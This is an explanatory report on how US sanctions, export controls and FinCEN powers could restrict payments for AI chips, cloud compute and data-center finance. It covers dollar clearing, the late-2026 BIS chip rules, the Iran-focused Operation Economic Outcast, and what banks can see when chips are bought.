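# Financial Sanctions on AI Chips, Cloud Computing and Data-Center Finance

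## Financial sanctions, export controls and the money behind AI computing

A financial sanction is a government order that forbids payments to or from particular people, companies or countries, or penalizes whoever makes them. Governments have long used such orders against states, banks, terrorist groups and arms dealers, but rarely to restrict artificial intelligence. The United States, which has gone furthest in trying to limit who can build advanced AI, has mainly controlled the export of chips. But AI developers also need money for chips, data centers, computing rented by the hour and programmers. Much of this money moves in dollars, through banks that US law can reach. Whether a government could limit AI by restricting payments depends largely on which payments it tries to stop.

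### Why governments aim at compute

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems and comes mostly from specialized chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments choose to restrict compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are information that anyone can easily copy, so a ban on sharing them is very hard to enforce. Chips are physical objects, which sellers can withhold and officials can count and test for performance. Training a leading model often takes thousands of them in one large data center, which uses so much electricity that outsiders can detect it. A handful of companies also dominate the main steps of production (chip design, fabrication and making the lithography machines that print the circuits), so a government needs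 only their cooperation.

Money has some of these properties. It is countable, banks can refuse customers, and dollar payments between foreign banks pass through a fairly small number of large banks in New York. But it lacks the physical trace that a data center leaves through its roof, power line and cooling equipment. To a bank, a payment for a thousand AI chips can look much like a payment for ordinary office servers.

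Sastry and colleagues also list weaknesses of compute governance, and these apply to limits enforced through banks too. Better algorithms and hardware let developers do more with fewer chips. Some specialized models are dangerous without needing much compute. Restrictions also give their targets a reason to evade them or build their own supply chain.

### A shipment and a payment

Export controls are rules that require a license to send listed goods, software or technology to certain places or users. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs them under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The rules cover the first shipment abroad, any later shipment from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a country. They attach to the item, so an Nvidia chip in a Malaysian warehouse stays subject to the EAR whoever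 owns it and whatever currency they paid in.

For years, BIS advised that renting cloud computing power to a foreigner was not an export because "the service provider is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). A November 2026 rule now makes a large exception to that advice for data centers that serve Chinese companies.

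The Entity List also focuses on goods, naming parties that may not receive specified items without a license from BIS. A listed company can keep its bank accounts, and a New York bank may process its payments unless the bank knows that it is financing an item connected with an export violation. General Prohibition 10, a separate provision of the EAR, forbids such financing.

A financial sanction targets a party and its money. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers US financial sanctions. The strongest is blocking, which requires US persons to freeze any property of the listed party that comes into their possession and bars them from dealing with that party, whether it wants to buy chips or anything else.

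So export controls cover some transactions that financial sanctions may not reach, and vice versa. For example, buying smuggled Nvidia servers with renminbi breaks the export rules but involves no dollars. A company that fills a data center with chips outside US jurisdiction needs no license from BIS, but if it borrows dollars to buy them, a sanction could cut off the loan.

### The route of a dollar payment

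Suppose a company in Singapore orders $50 million of AI servers from a manufacturer in Taiwan and agrees to pay in dollars. The money passes through New York even though no American is a party to the sale.

The buyer instructs its bank in Singapore to pay, and the bank deducts $50 million from the buyer's account. The Singapore bank moves dollars to other banks through a correspondent account, which it holds at a bank in New York. It instructs the New York bank, usually over the SWIFT messaging network, to take $50 million from that account and pass it to the manufacturer's bank in Taiwan. If the Taiwanese bank has an account at the same New York bank, the New York bank debits one account and credits the other. If it does not, the New York bank sends the money to a second US bank over Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, or CHIPS, a clearing system that large banks own, and the second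 bank credits the Taiwanese bank's account. In either case, the Taiwanese bank then credits the manufacturer.

US law applies in the middle of this chain because the New York bank is a US person. Before moving the money, it compares the names in the payment instruction with OFAC's list. If the buyer is a blocked party, the bank must freeze the $50 million and can neither send it on to the seller nor return it to Singapore. If the Singapore bank removed the buyer's name from the message to get the payment through, it may itself have broken US law by causing the New York bank to commit a violation.

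The United States can also threaten a foreign bank's correspondent account. Secondary sanctions penalize foreigners, often banks, for dealing with a sanctioned party, even where no US person is involved. A bank penalized this way can lose its account in New York, and without one it cannot easily make dollar payments for any customer. Most banks value that ability far more than the business of a single chip buyer.

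US control over payments has gaps. If buyer and seller both keep dollar accounts at the same bank in Singapore, that bank can move the $50 million on its own books without sending an instruction to New York. If they agree on renminbi and use Chinese banks, the payment has no natural link to US jurisdiction, leaving only the threat of secondary sanctions.

### Where the money goes

Four kinds of payment support AI computing. They differ in what the payer gets and in how often the payer has to pay again.

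| Flow | Who pays whom | What the money buys | When it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Data-center operator to server maker, server maker to chip designer | Hardware that the buyer keeps | Per order, sometimes with a deposit |
| Rented compute | Cloud customer to cloud provider | Time on someone else's chips | Repeatedly, or in advance for a fixed term |
| Data-center finance | Lenders and investors to the owner | Land, buildings, power supply and chips | In stages while construction goes on |
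| Research work | Employer to researcher | Skilled labor | Monthly, often with shares on top |

Data-center operators often pay a server maker or reseller for AI chips rather than the company that designed them. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro buy the chips, build them into servers with memory and networking equipment, and sell the servers, sometimes through a distributor. The operator's bank then sees the seller's name, and the designer's name appears only one or two payments further along the chain.

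Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up 110 percent from a year earlier. The company expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, and Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* notes that this forecast assumes no data-center compute revenue from China. End users paid more than Nvidia received, since its revenue excludes server makers' margins, other machine parts and competing chips. Forbidden purchases would be a small share of the very large and mostly lawful trade that an enforcer would have to search.

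Adding these flows together would overstate the total, because the same money passes through several of them. A lender lends to the owner of a data center, who pays a server maker, who pays Nvidia. Later a cloud customer pays rent to the owner, who uses it to repay the lender. This helps enforcers, who may discover a chip purchase that nobody noticed at the time of sale when the owner looks for a loan or a tenant.

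### Visibility and interruptibility

A government could use one of these payments for enforcement if it is both visible and interruptible. A payment is visible if an enforcer, or a bank acting on the enforcer's behalf, can tell from available records that the payment supports forbidden computing. It is interruptible if stopping it in time would stop or seriously delay that computing.

Stopping payments for rented compute can cut off access quickly, but it can be hard to see who is behind the payments. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, point out that cloud providers already meter use for billing and can in principle adjust or revoke access in real time. A customer who stops paying can therefore lose access within days. But Tang and Tran also cite reports of Chinese-linked customers who reached cloud services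 through intermediaries that hid who they were. A bank handling such a payment sees only one company with an unremarkable name paying another for "services".

The opposite case is a loan from a Chinese state bank to a data center in China. The borrower may announce the loan, but foreign enforcers can do very little about it because it is in renminbi, between two Chinese parties, and involves no bank in New York.

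Timing also matters because a chip keeps working after the buyer has paid for it, with no further expense except running it. An investigator who traces the purchase six months later has evidence for a prosecution but has not stopped any computing. A freeze before delivery can stop the purchase if the buyer has no other money or bank. A large buyer usually has both, so the freeze delays the purchase only for as long as it takes to switch.

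### The US chip rules in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no international agreement capped compute for countries or companies. The main current test of limiting compute is therefore a set of rules that one government wrote and enforces well beyond its borders.

Under the central rule, an exporter needs a license to supply advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, or to any affiliate whose ultimate parent is there, even if the affiliate is in Singapore or Frankfurt. The same applies to Macau and the other countries in the EAR's Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes. BIS introduced the requirement in November 2023. In January 2025 it moved the part covering the most powerful chips into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, and four months later it announced that it would not enforce that scheme. After exporters asked whether the older requirement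 still applied, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that it did. The guidance allows legitimate data-center operators who otherwise comply with the rules to keep using and servicing chips they already have "until further notice".

A further rule took effect on November 19, 2026, mainly to restrict remote access to GPUs. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that controlled goods will be diverted to a forbidden user or country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered buyers in those five countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the license requirement also covers the United Arab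 Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties, and that the rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's announcement (2026) described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury, which runs US financial sanctions, thus helped write an export control but did not use its own powers over payments.

While these rules tightened, Washington eased its licensing policy for one class of chip. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send Nvidia's H200 to China under a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips, if the chips ship from the United States to users in China or Macau. Chinese-owned companies elsewhere still face the presumption of denial, so a Chinese firm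 has a better chance of getting a license for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

An applicant's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume sold for use in the United States, and its exports may not delay American orders. A US laboratory must test the chips before they leave. The customer in China must screen its own users, and the applicant must name remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. BIS sets no condition in the rule's preamble on who finances the purchase or which bank carries the payment. The financial part of the policy is a 25 percent tariff, which the government can collect, according to Tang and Tran, because the Taiwanese-made chips pass through a US laboratory.

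The House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed the licensing records on November 19, 2026. The Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications by May 11, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. BIS cleared 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are now on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military, although only Tencent was on it when Commerce granted the licenses, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. That list is separate from the Entity List and OFAC's blocking list, and being on it did not prevent Tencent's approval.

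Far fewer chips arrived than Washington had approved. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that none had been delivered by May and a Commerce official's testimony in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Business Today puts Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter to October, roughly 2.2 percent of its data-center revenue. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November that the company had since halted all H200 shipments to China, including those Washington had already licensed. No public record shows that AMD has done the same.

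Chinese policy, as well as American licensing, limited China's chip imports. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing approved imports selectively, sometimes on condition that the buyer also purchase Chinese chips, and warned firms against foreign chips they did not strictly need. They also doubt that the license conditions have much effect after delivery, because a buyer in China can redirect chips, a shell company can hide the real user, and American inspectors have little leverage there. Control is strongest before the chip leaves the seller, which is also when the buyer has to raise the money.

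## The legal powers that can stop a payment, and who holds them

The US Treasury holds nearly all the powers that could stop a chip buyer's payment, whereas the Commerce Department decides whether the chips can be shipped. Within the Treasury, OFAC shares these powers with FinCEN, the financial intelligence unit, which can shut banks out of the US financial system over money laundering. Other Treasury officials police American investment in Chinese technology. Congress and successive presidents created most of these powers to deal with terrorism, drug money and weapons programs, so they apply to some AI companies but not to others in much the same business.

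### Blocking under emergency-powers law

OFAC's power to block comes from the president. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the president can declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that arises largely abroad. He can then prohibit bank transfers and dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. An executive order sets out the conduct that can put someone on the sanctions list. OFAC compiles a file of evidence, which may include classified material, and adds the target without asking a court or giving warning.

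A listing takes effect at once. It also covers any company in which blocked parties together own 50 percent or more, even if OFAC has never named it. OFAC can fine a US bank for letting a prohibited payment through, even if the bank did not know it was prohibited. Preparing the file for a listing often takes months, but IEEPA lets the government freeze property during an investigation.

The law requires a foreign interest, so it gives the Treasury little power over an American developer that pays an American cloud provider. It also exempts trade in "information or informational materials", and in 2020 two federal courts relied partly on that exemption to stop the first Trump administration from banning TikTok. A company could try the same argument to defend selling access to a chatbot, but not to defend buying servers.

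### The Sweet Ocean network

On August 24, 2026, OFAC blocked a small trading network in Hong Kong and mainland China. The U.S. Treasury set out its allegations in *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*, which announced a sanctions campaign called Operation Economic Outcast. Treasury alleged that Sweet Ocean Industrial Limited, a Hong Kong company, acted as an intermediary in buying laser optics equipment and other sensitive goods for Malek Ashtar University of Technology, which is under Iran's defense ministry. An associate in China allegedly arranged the purchase of an accelerometer, an instrument used to guide missiles and aircraft.

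Four other Hong Kong companies, Feili, Minvur, Feisu and Guska, each sent tens of thousands of dollars to Sweet Ocean and its network, according to Treasury. Three of them allegedly also served as fronts for Iranian exchange houses, which move money abroad for clients under sanctions. A Malaysian company and a fifth Hong Kong firm paid Sweet Ocean several times. DEC Photonics, also in Hong Kong, repeatedly paid a related company in Shenzhen.

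OFAC listed Sweet Ocean, the Malaysian company, the fifth Hong Kong firm and DEC Photonics under Executive Order 13382, which covers support for the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It listed the four payment companies under Executive Order 13902, for operating in Iran's financial sector, so it did not have to show that they knew what the payments were for.

All the transfers Treasury described had already gone through. A bank handling any of them would have seen one Hong Kong trading company paying another a sum any small wholesaler might pay. The listing could make the next payment harder but could not recover the goods.

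Derek Scissors, who tracks Chinese overseas investment at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks even that is optimistic. He told Business Standard that people can create substitute companies faster than Washington can list them, and that the dozens it had named "exist in a universe of tens of thousands". According to the article, the targets are private firms with little known exposure to the United States.

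OFAC's pace in 2025 supports his view, since it made more than 875 Iran-related listings that year (gCaptain, 2026) and at that rate would need over two decades to list even 20,000 companies, assuming nobody formed new ones. In November 2026 FinCEN estimated that transactions potentially linked to Iranian shadow banking totaled $14.7 billion between January 2025 and August 2026. That period ends just as the new campaign began, so the estimate cannot be used to judge whether the campaign worked, but the hundreds of listings in 2025 had clearly not shut down the network.

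Treasury can partly counter the use of new shell companies by listing the people and owners behind a blocked company. In May 2026, OFAC blocked Mustad, a Hong Kong company that it accused of arranging weapons purchases for Iran. The following month it added Mustad's director, two employees and a Shanghai subsidiary, according to i24NEWS's *US Treasury sanctions nine over Iran weapons procurement networks*. The 50 percent rule already covered the subsidiary because Mustad wholly owned it, but banks screen payments by name and might not have known about the ownership. A new shell company has to open a bank account and persuade suppliers to deal with it, and both are harder if its director is on the list.

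This answer is stronger for AI chips than for laser parts. A month-old company can order one accelerometer without attracting much notice, but if it orders $50 million of servers, it has to explain to a server maker and at least one bank where the money came from. Far fewer companies sell advanced AI servers than sell laboratory equipment. Scissors's objection would still hold if the real buyer could use an established company with a clean name, or a bank that did not ask about the source of the money.

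### Secondary sanctions on foreign banks

Secondary sanctions put pressure on the banks that serve shell companies, and those banks are much harder to replace than the companies. Under the Iran program, if a foreign bank knowingly handles a "significant" transaction for certain listed parties, OFAC can forbid or restrict the bank's US correspondent accounts, or block the bank outright. Secondary sanctions rest on statutes and executive orders, each tied to a particular country or threat. Since December 2023, for example, one order has allowed sanctions on banks that support Russia's war industry.

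In August, OFAC widened the Iran program by making determinations under Executive Order 13902 for five more sectors of the Iranian economy, including technology. It can now sanction anyone, anywhere, who operates in that sector. Mondaq's *Treasury Launches "Operation Economic Outcast" And Expands Sanctions Pressure On Iran* advises firms that never considered themselves exposed to Iran sanctions to reassess their exposure. A company that builds an AI data center in Iran would be an obvious target, and a foreign bank that paid for it would be taking a serious risk.

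A threat of sanctions can work faster than a listing, because a bank may drop a customer as soon as it hears of the risk. Treasury promised that, before penalties began, each country would have a "defined timeline" to end the activity Treasury had identified. When reporters asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent why he did not penalize all the offenders immediately, he replied, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" (The Maritime Executive, *US Treasury Says Sanctions on Iran's Bankers Are Coming Soon*).

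Several banks did go on the list in the months that followed:

- VTB, one of Russia's largest banks, which OFAC accused of helping Iran evade sanctions, as U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions* announced. OFAC had already blocked VTB in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, so this listing changed less than the headline suggests.
- A bank that gave Iran access to international banking, in an action that U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime’s Financial Lifelines in Türkiye* described as cutting Iran's channels there.
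- Iraq's International Development Bank, along with several Iranian offshore banks, on October 15. OFAC accused the Iraqi bank of supplying Iran with dollars, according to Shafaq News' *US sanctions Iraqi bank in Iran-linked network* (2026).

The August package spared large Chinese banks, and Treasury does not appear to have sanctioned one since. On November 23 it sanctioned exchange houses, front companies and individuals. AFP's *US sanctions alleged Iran ‘shadow-banking’ networks* reports that at least eight of the companies were in Dubai, one in Turkey and one in Hong Kong. Yet the largest route in FinCEN's estimate, worth $2.6 billion, ran through banks in China to the United Arab Emirates, according to JNS's *US government sanctions more than two dozen people, entities*.

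The United States has restricted Bank of Kunlun, which belongs to the Chinese state oil company CNPC, since 2012, but Kunlun is small and specialized. Sanctions on one of China's largest banks would disrupt trade well beyond Iran, and Beijing would probably retaliate. NDTV's *US' Iran D-Day Threat Hinges On Willingness To Hit China* mentions critical minerals and medicines as likely pressure points. In May, China ordered its companies not to comply with US sanctions on five oil refiners, forcing its biggest banks to choose between obeying the order and keeping their access to dollars. Until then, Chinese state firms had mostly complied with US sanctions on Iran to protect that access.

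Their compliance suggests that the threat has some effect even when nobody carries it out. But it is likely to weaken if Washington visibly avoids acting on it, and the sanctions experts Raufoglu consulted for *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?* thought the campaign would work only if Washington followed through. The difficulty would be greater over AI chips, because lending to Chinese technology companies matters more to China's large banks than their side business with Iran.

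No secondary sanctions program covers the diversion of AI chips to China. A Singapore bank that finances such a purchase risks losing its New York account under current programs only if the deal also involves someone listed for another reason, such as ties to Iran or Russia.

### FinCEN's special measures

FinCEN can cut off a foreign bank without putting it on OFAC's list. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 applies when the Treasury finds reasonable grounds to consider a foreign bank, a country or a type of transaction a "primary money laundering concern". FinCEN can then require US banks to keep extra records or identify an account's beneficial owners. Its most severe measure bars US banks from keeping correspondent accounts for the foreign bank, but does not freeze any assets.

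Before imposing that measure, FinCEN must publish a proposed rule and consider comments, which can take months or years. Markets usually react before the rule is final. In September 2005, FinCEN proposed to cut off Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau that handled North Korean money. Depositors rushed to withdraw their funds within days, although FinCEN did not issue the final rule until March 2007.

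Congress has since created faster versions for particular problems. In June 2025, FinCEN used a 2024 law on fentanyl trafficking to issue orders against two Mexican banks and a brokerage, without first proposing a rule. Mexico's banking regulator took over management of both banks the next day. A similar law for chip smuggling would let the Treasury act within days, but Congress has not passed one.

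Without it, FinCEN would have to show a money-laundering problem. It might be able to, because US law counts smuggling goods out of the country among the crimes whose proceeds can be laundered, and prosecutors have brought laundering charges against people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips. The case would be weak against a bank that handled one such payment, but much stronger against a bank that repeatedly served smugglers after warnings.

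FinCEN can also target a group of payments. On October 1, 2026, it proposed to prohibit transfers of funds involving the "Sub-Agents" of A7, a Russia-linked payment network, while OFAC listed the network itself (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *OFAC Expands Operation Economic Outcast With Actions Targeting Iranian Procurement*, 2026). Scissors identified the replacement of member companies as a problem. A rule that covers a network could in principle keep working after its members are replaced, provided banks can recognize the new ones.

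Under another part of the PATRIOT Act, the Treasury or the attorney general can also subpoena records from a foreign bank that has a US correspondent account. Since 2021 the subpoena can cover records of any account at the bank, including records kept abroad. If the bank refuses, the government can order US banks to close the bank's correspondent account within ten business days. Eurasia Review's *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Iran’s Shadow Fleet Networks* reports that FinCEN issued its first subpoena of this kind in 2026, in an investigation of a Greek bank's possible ties to Iran. In a criminal investigation of chip smuggling, the Justice Department could use the same power to find out from a Singapore or Malaysian bank who funded a buyer. Local secrecy law might still block disclosure, and the records could arrive long after the buyer received the chips.

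### Limits on American investors

Two other programs already name AI or AI companies, but they restrict where Americans invest and do not stop a Chinese company from spending its own money.

The older one bans Americans from trading the securities of certain Chinese companies. It rests on a November 2020 executive order that President Biden rewrote in June 2021. OFAC can list companies in China's defense or surveillance technology sectors. Starting 60 days after a company is listed, Americans may not buy its publicly traded shares or bonds, and they have a year from the listing to sell what they own. The company keeps its bank accounts, and Americans can still trade goods with it if the export rules allow. Unlike blocking, the ban does not extend automatically to subsidiaries.

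OFAC's list includes Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and several AI companies that develop facial recognition. One of these AI companies, SenseTime, was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong when OFAC listed it on December 10, 2021. SenseTime postponed the sale and excluded American investors, whom the listing barred from buying its shares. It still raised more than $700 million, and its shares began trading less than three weeks later.

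The newer program restricts private American investment. In August 2023, President Biden declared an emergency over the progress of "countries of concern" in sensitive technologies and told the Treasury to write the restrictions. They took effect on January 2, 2025, and cover investment in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

For AI, the rules depend partly on compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company developing a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. If the model is trained with more than 10^23 operations but does not exceed those limits, they may invest but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. They may not invest in a company developing AI intended only for military,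 intelligence or mass-surveillance use, regardless of compute.

Investors have to find out what a company is training, because the Treasury publishes no list of forbidden companies. The ban applies as soon as the facts meet the definition, and the Treasury can order an investor to sell. The ban covers equity, joint ventures and loans that carry equity-like rights such as a board seat. It does not cover ordinary bank loans, nor does it cover payments for chips and cloud rental, because those are purchases.

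Congress wrote the program into law in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defense law that President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies and extends the program to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. It gives the Treasury 450 days, until mid-March 2027, to issue new regulations. The existing rules apply until new ones replace them.

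The act also authorizes the president to block foreign companies covered by the program if they knowingly conduct significant operations in the defense or surveillance technology sector of a country of concern. The government may therefore need no new emergency order to block a Chinese AI company that sells surveillance systems to the police. This provision probably would not cover an ordinary commercial developer that trains a very large model.

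### Bessent's claim about OFAC

In a CNBC interview on November 13, 2026, Bessent said OFAC "has no control over things like this, in terms of exports". He was explaining why the Treasury had not acted against Megaspeed, a Singapore chip buyer he wanted Commerce to put on the Entity List.

Sanctions law can stop exports as well as payments. IEEPA allows the president to prohibit the "exportation" of property in which foreigners have an interest. OFAC's Iran regulations forbid almost all exports of goods, technology and services to Iran by US persons, and OFAC licenses the exceptions. Blocking a party also stops American sales to it. BIS rules go further and require foreigners to get a license before sending goods subject to US export rules to parties that OFAC blocks under several programs, including the weapons order used against Sweet Ocean.

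OFAC also acts against people who obtain goods in breach of export controls. In May 2026, OFAC worked with the Commerce Department and the FBI to list an Iranian network that had allegedly impersonated small American businesses to buy encryption software and network equipment. Kurdistan24's *Washington Unmasks Iranian Network Allegedly Defrauding U.S. Tech Firms* reports that the network shipped some of the goods through front companies in Dubai. A chip smuggler could use the same method.

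Bessent was closer to the truth about the Treasury's existing programs. The Iranian network's customer was a sanctioned defense ministry. But no current executive order allows OFAC to block a Singapore company solely for diverting chips to a commercial data center in China. OFAC would need evidence of other conduct, such as support for a weapons program.

President Trump could close that gap with a new order, without Congress. The emergency declared in 2023 already concerns AI in China, and he could extend it or declare another. In the same interview, Bessent rejected the idea that Congress needed to act, saying "We have all the authorities that we need", according to The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*. He is right about foreign buyers if those authorities include the power to issue new orders, and in that case OFAC's absence is the administration's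 choice.

Existing powers reach different AI targets as follows.

| Target | Power available in late 2026 | What further action would need |
|---|---|---|
| Company building AI systems in Iran | Blocking under the technology determination | An OFAC listing |
| Foreign company knowingly using AI secrets stolen by hackers | Blocking under the cyber sanctions order, if the theft threatens US security | Evidence and an OFAC listing |
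| Chinese developer of a very large commercial model | Ban on US equity investment | A new executive order to block it |
| Singapore reseller diverting chips to China | Export controls and prosecution | A new executive order to block it |
| Foreign bank that pays for diverted chips | FinCEN measures, if it is a laundering concern | A new order or law for secondary sanctions |
| American developer using an American cloud | None of the foreign sanctions powers | An act of Congress |

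The cyber order, in the second row, could matter more as trained models become more valuable. As OFAC applied it in August, it covers a foreign commercial entity that uses intellectual property or confidential business information for competitive advantage, knowing it was stolen by hacking. Stolen model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, would plausibly qualify. OFAC would still have to trace the weights to the company, which may be difficult if the company has trained the model further and renamed it.

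### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU can freeze assets and forbid its citizens and companies to provide money to a listed party. All 27 member governments must agree in the Council, so one government can delay or prevent a listing. The EU could already list an AI company that supported cyberattacks or Russia's war effort, but a freeze for exceeding a compute limit would need a new legal framework. In January 2025, the European Commission asked member states to review their companies' investments abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, but it did not ban any of them.

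A British minister can act faster. Under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, the government can create a new sanctions program by regulation and list anyone it has reasonable grounds to suspect of the conduct the regulation describes. In urgent cases it can copy a US, EU, Canadian or Australian listing for 56 days while it builds its own case, and can extend that period once. The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation, part of the British Treasury, enforces the resulting asset freezes.

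British and EU freezes bind banks in their own territory, and they could matter a good deal to a chip buyer that keeps its money in London or Frankfurt. Neither Britain nor the EU has the power over payments between third countries that the United States gets from dollar clearing. In FinCEN's Iran estimate, $922 million of the suspected money went to the United Arab Emirates through banks in the United Kingdom, so British cooperation would help with payments like these.

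## What a bank can see when someone buys AI chips

Treasury and Commerce can use their powers over payments only if someone recognizes the relevant payment. When a Singapore company buys $50 million of AI servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, at least three banks may handle the money. The Singapore bank opened the buyer's account, so it should know who owns the company, what business it claims to be in and where its money usually comes from. The New York bank is the most firmly subject to US law but knows the least about the deal, because it has little more than the payment message.

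### Wires and letters of credit

That message gives the payer's and payee's names, account numbers and usually addresses, along with the banks involved, the amount and the date. It has room for a short note, where companies typically put an invoice number, but nobody has to state what is being bought.

A bank learns more about a sale when the buyer uses a letter of credit. This is a bank's promise to pay the seller once the seller presents certain documents, usually an invoice and proof of shipment. The bank's records may include the customer's end-use certificates and export documents, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN and the US Department of Commerce Issue Joint Alert*.

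| What the bank might want to know | Plain wire | Letter of credit |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays whom | Names, accounts, usually addresses | The same, plus the recipient named on the shipping papers |
| What the goods are | Often only an invoice number | The seller's description |
| Where they are going | Nothing | The stated destination of the shipment |
| Which chip is inside | Nothing | Only if the seller names it, and truthfully |
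| Who will use it | Nothing | Only if the file includes an end-use certificate, which the buyer can falsify |

The bank checks whether the documents match the terms of the letter of credit, but it does not inspect the goods. Alberto Almaraz, a trade compliance specialist, said in Global Trade Review's *US puts banks in crosshairs of export control regime* that "bankers are not engineers". Even an honest invoice may give only a server's part number, and a clerk would have to know that this model holds eight restricted chips.

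A smuggler can also avoid creating the file by paying without a letter of credit. Letters of credit mainly protect a seller who fears that the buyer will not pay, so a buyer who puts down a deposit and pays the balance before delivery does not need one. In the smuggling cases whose payments are public, prosecutors mostly describe wire transfers.

### Why the payer is often not the user

Server makers and resellers stand between the chip designer and the user, and each sale involves a separate payment. *The Wall Street Journal* traced one chain of sales, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and sold them in 32 server racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for around $100 million. Indosat placed the order after securing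 INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, as the customer for the machines.

A bank that handled the $100 million would have seen an Indonesian telephone company paying a Californian manufacturer. INF Tech's payments to Indosat would have been separate, perhaps through other banks. Lawyers told the *Journal* that the arrangement complied with US rules at the time. Such a sale has needed a license since November 2026, but the payment for an unlicensed sale would look the same to a bank.

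Chip companies have trouble following these chains too. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a Center for a New American Security paper, Grunewald and Fist (2025) blame the law's incentives. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules willfully, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine companies without evidence that they knew of a violation. Companies therefore have reason to check only enough to stay out of trouble. They often do not know where their chips end up, and their banks are one step further from the goods.

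Buyers can also hide chips in larger orders. C4ADS, a Washington research group that uses public records to investigate illicit networks, examined contracts signed by Chinese universities and research institutes. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips were often part of orders covering many products and vendors. One payment might therefore cover storage, networking and software as well as four restricted chips. Regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products often handled the sales.

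### General Prohibition 10

General Prohibition 10 is the export rule that can make a bank liable for its customer's violation. It forbids anyone to finance or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation connected with that item has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. It applies to banks of any nationality and to transactions in any currency. A Malaysian bank that knowingly lends ringgit for a smuggled server breaks the rule just as a New York bank would, although BIS has far less leverage over a bank with no American business.

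A bank's liability under the EAR depends on its "knowledge", which the regulations define broadly. A bank has knowledge of a violation if it is certain of one or aware that one is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness if the bank consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. A bank may therefore have knowledge if an officer sees that the shipping papers name a Thai buyer while a company in Shenzhen is paying, and decides not to ask why. A bank that saw only a wire message with two unremarkable names would probably not be liable. OFAC, by contrast, can penalize a bank regardless of what it knew.

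### The 2024 guidance

BIS had long asked banks to help it catch exporters who broke its rules. *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions*, published on October 9, 2024, explains how banks can avoid breaking General Prohibition 10 themselves.

A bank should first check a customer against BIS's lists of restricted parties, including the Entity List, before accepting it and regularly afterward. Where appropriate, the bank should also check the customer and the customer's own customers against lists of companies that have shipped certain high-priority goods to Russia since 2023. A match does not oblige the bank to refuse service, but BIS recommends that the bank find out whether the customer trades in items subject to the EAR and, if so, ask it to certify that it has adequate controls. The shipment lists exist because of the war in Ukraine, and BIS did not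 recommend an equivalent list of companies that have sent AI chips to China.

The second step takes place after a payment has gone through. BIS accepts that banks usually lack the information to judge each transaction beforehand, so it asks them to look back for warning signs. It treats four as strong evidence of evasion:

- The customer refuses to give details of the end user, the intended use or its own ownership.
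- A party's name matches or resembles one on a restricted-party list.
- A party shares an address with a company on the Entity List or OFAC's blocking list, or uses an address that BIS has linked to diversion.
- Someone reroutes a payment at the last minute, so that money due from a country of concern arrives through another country or company.

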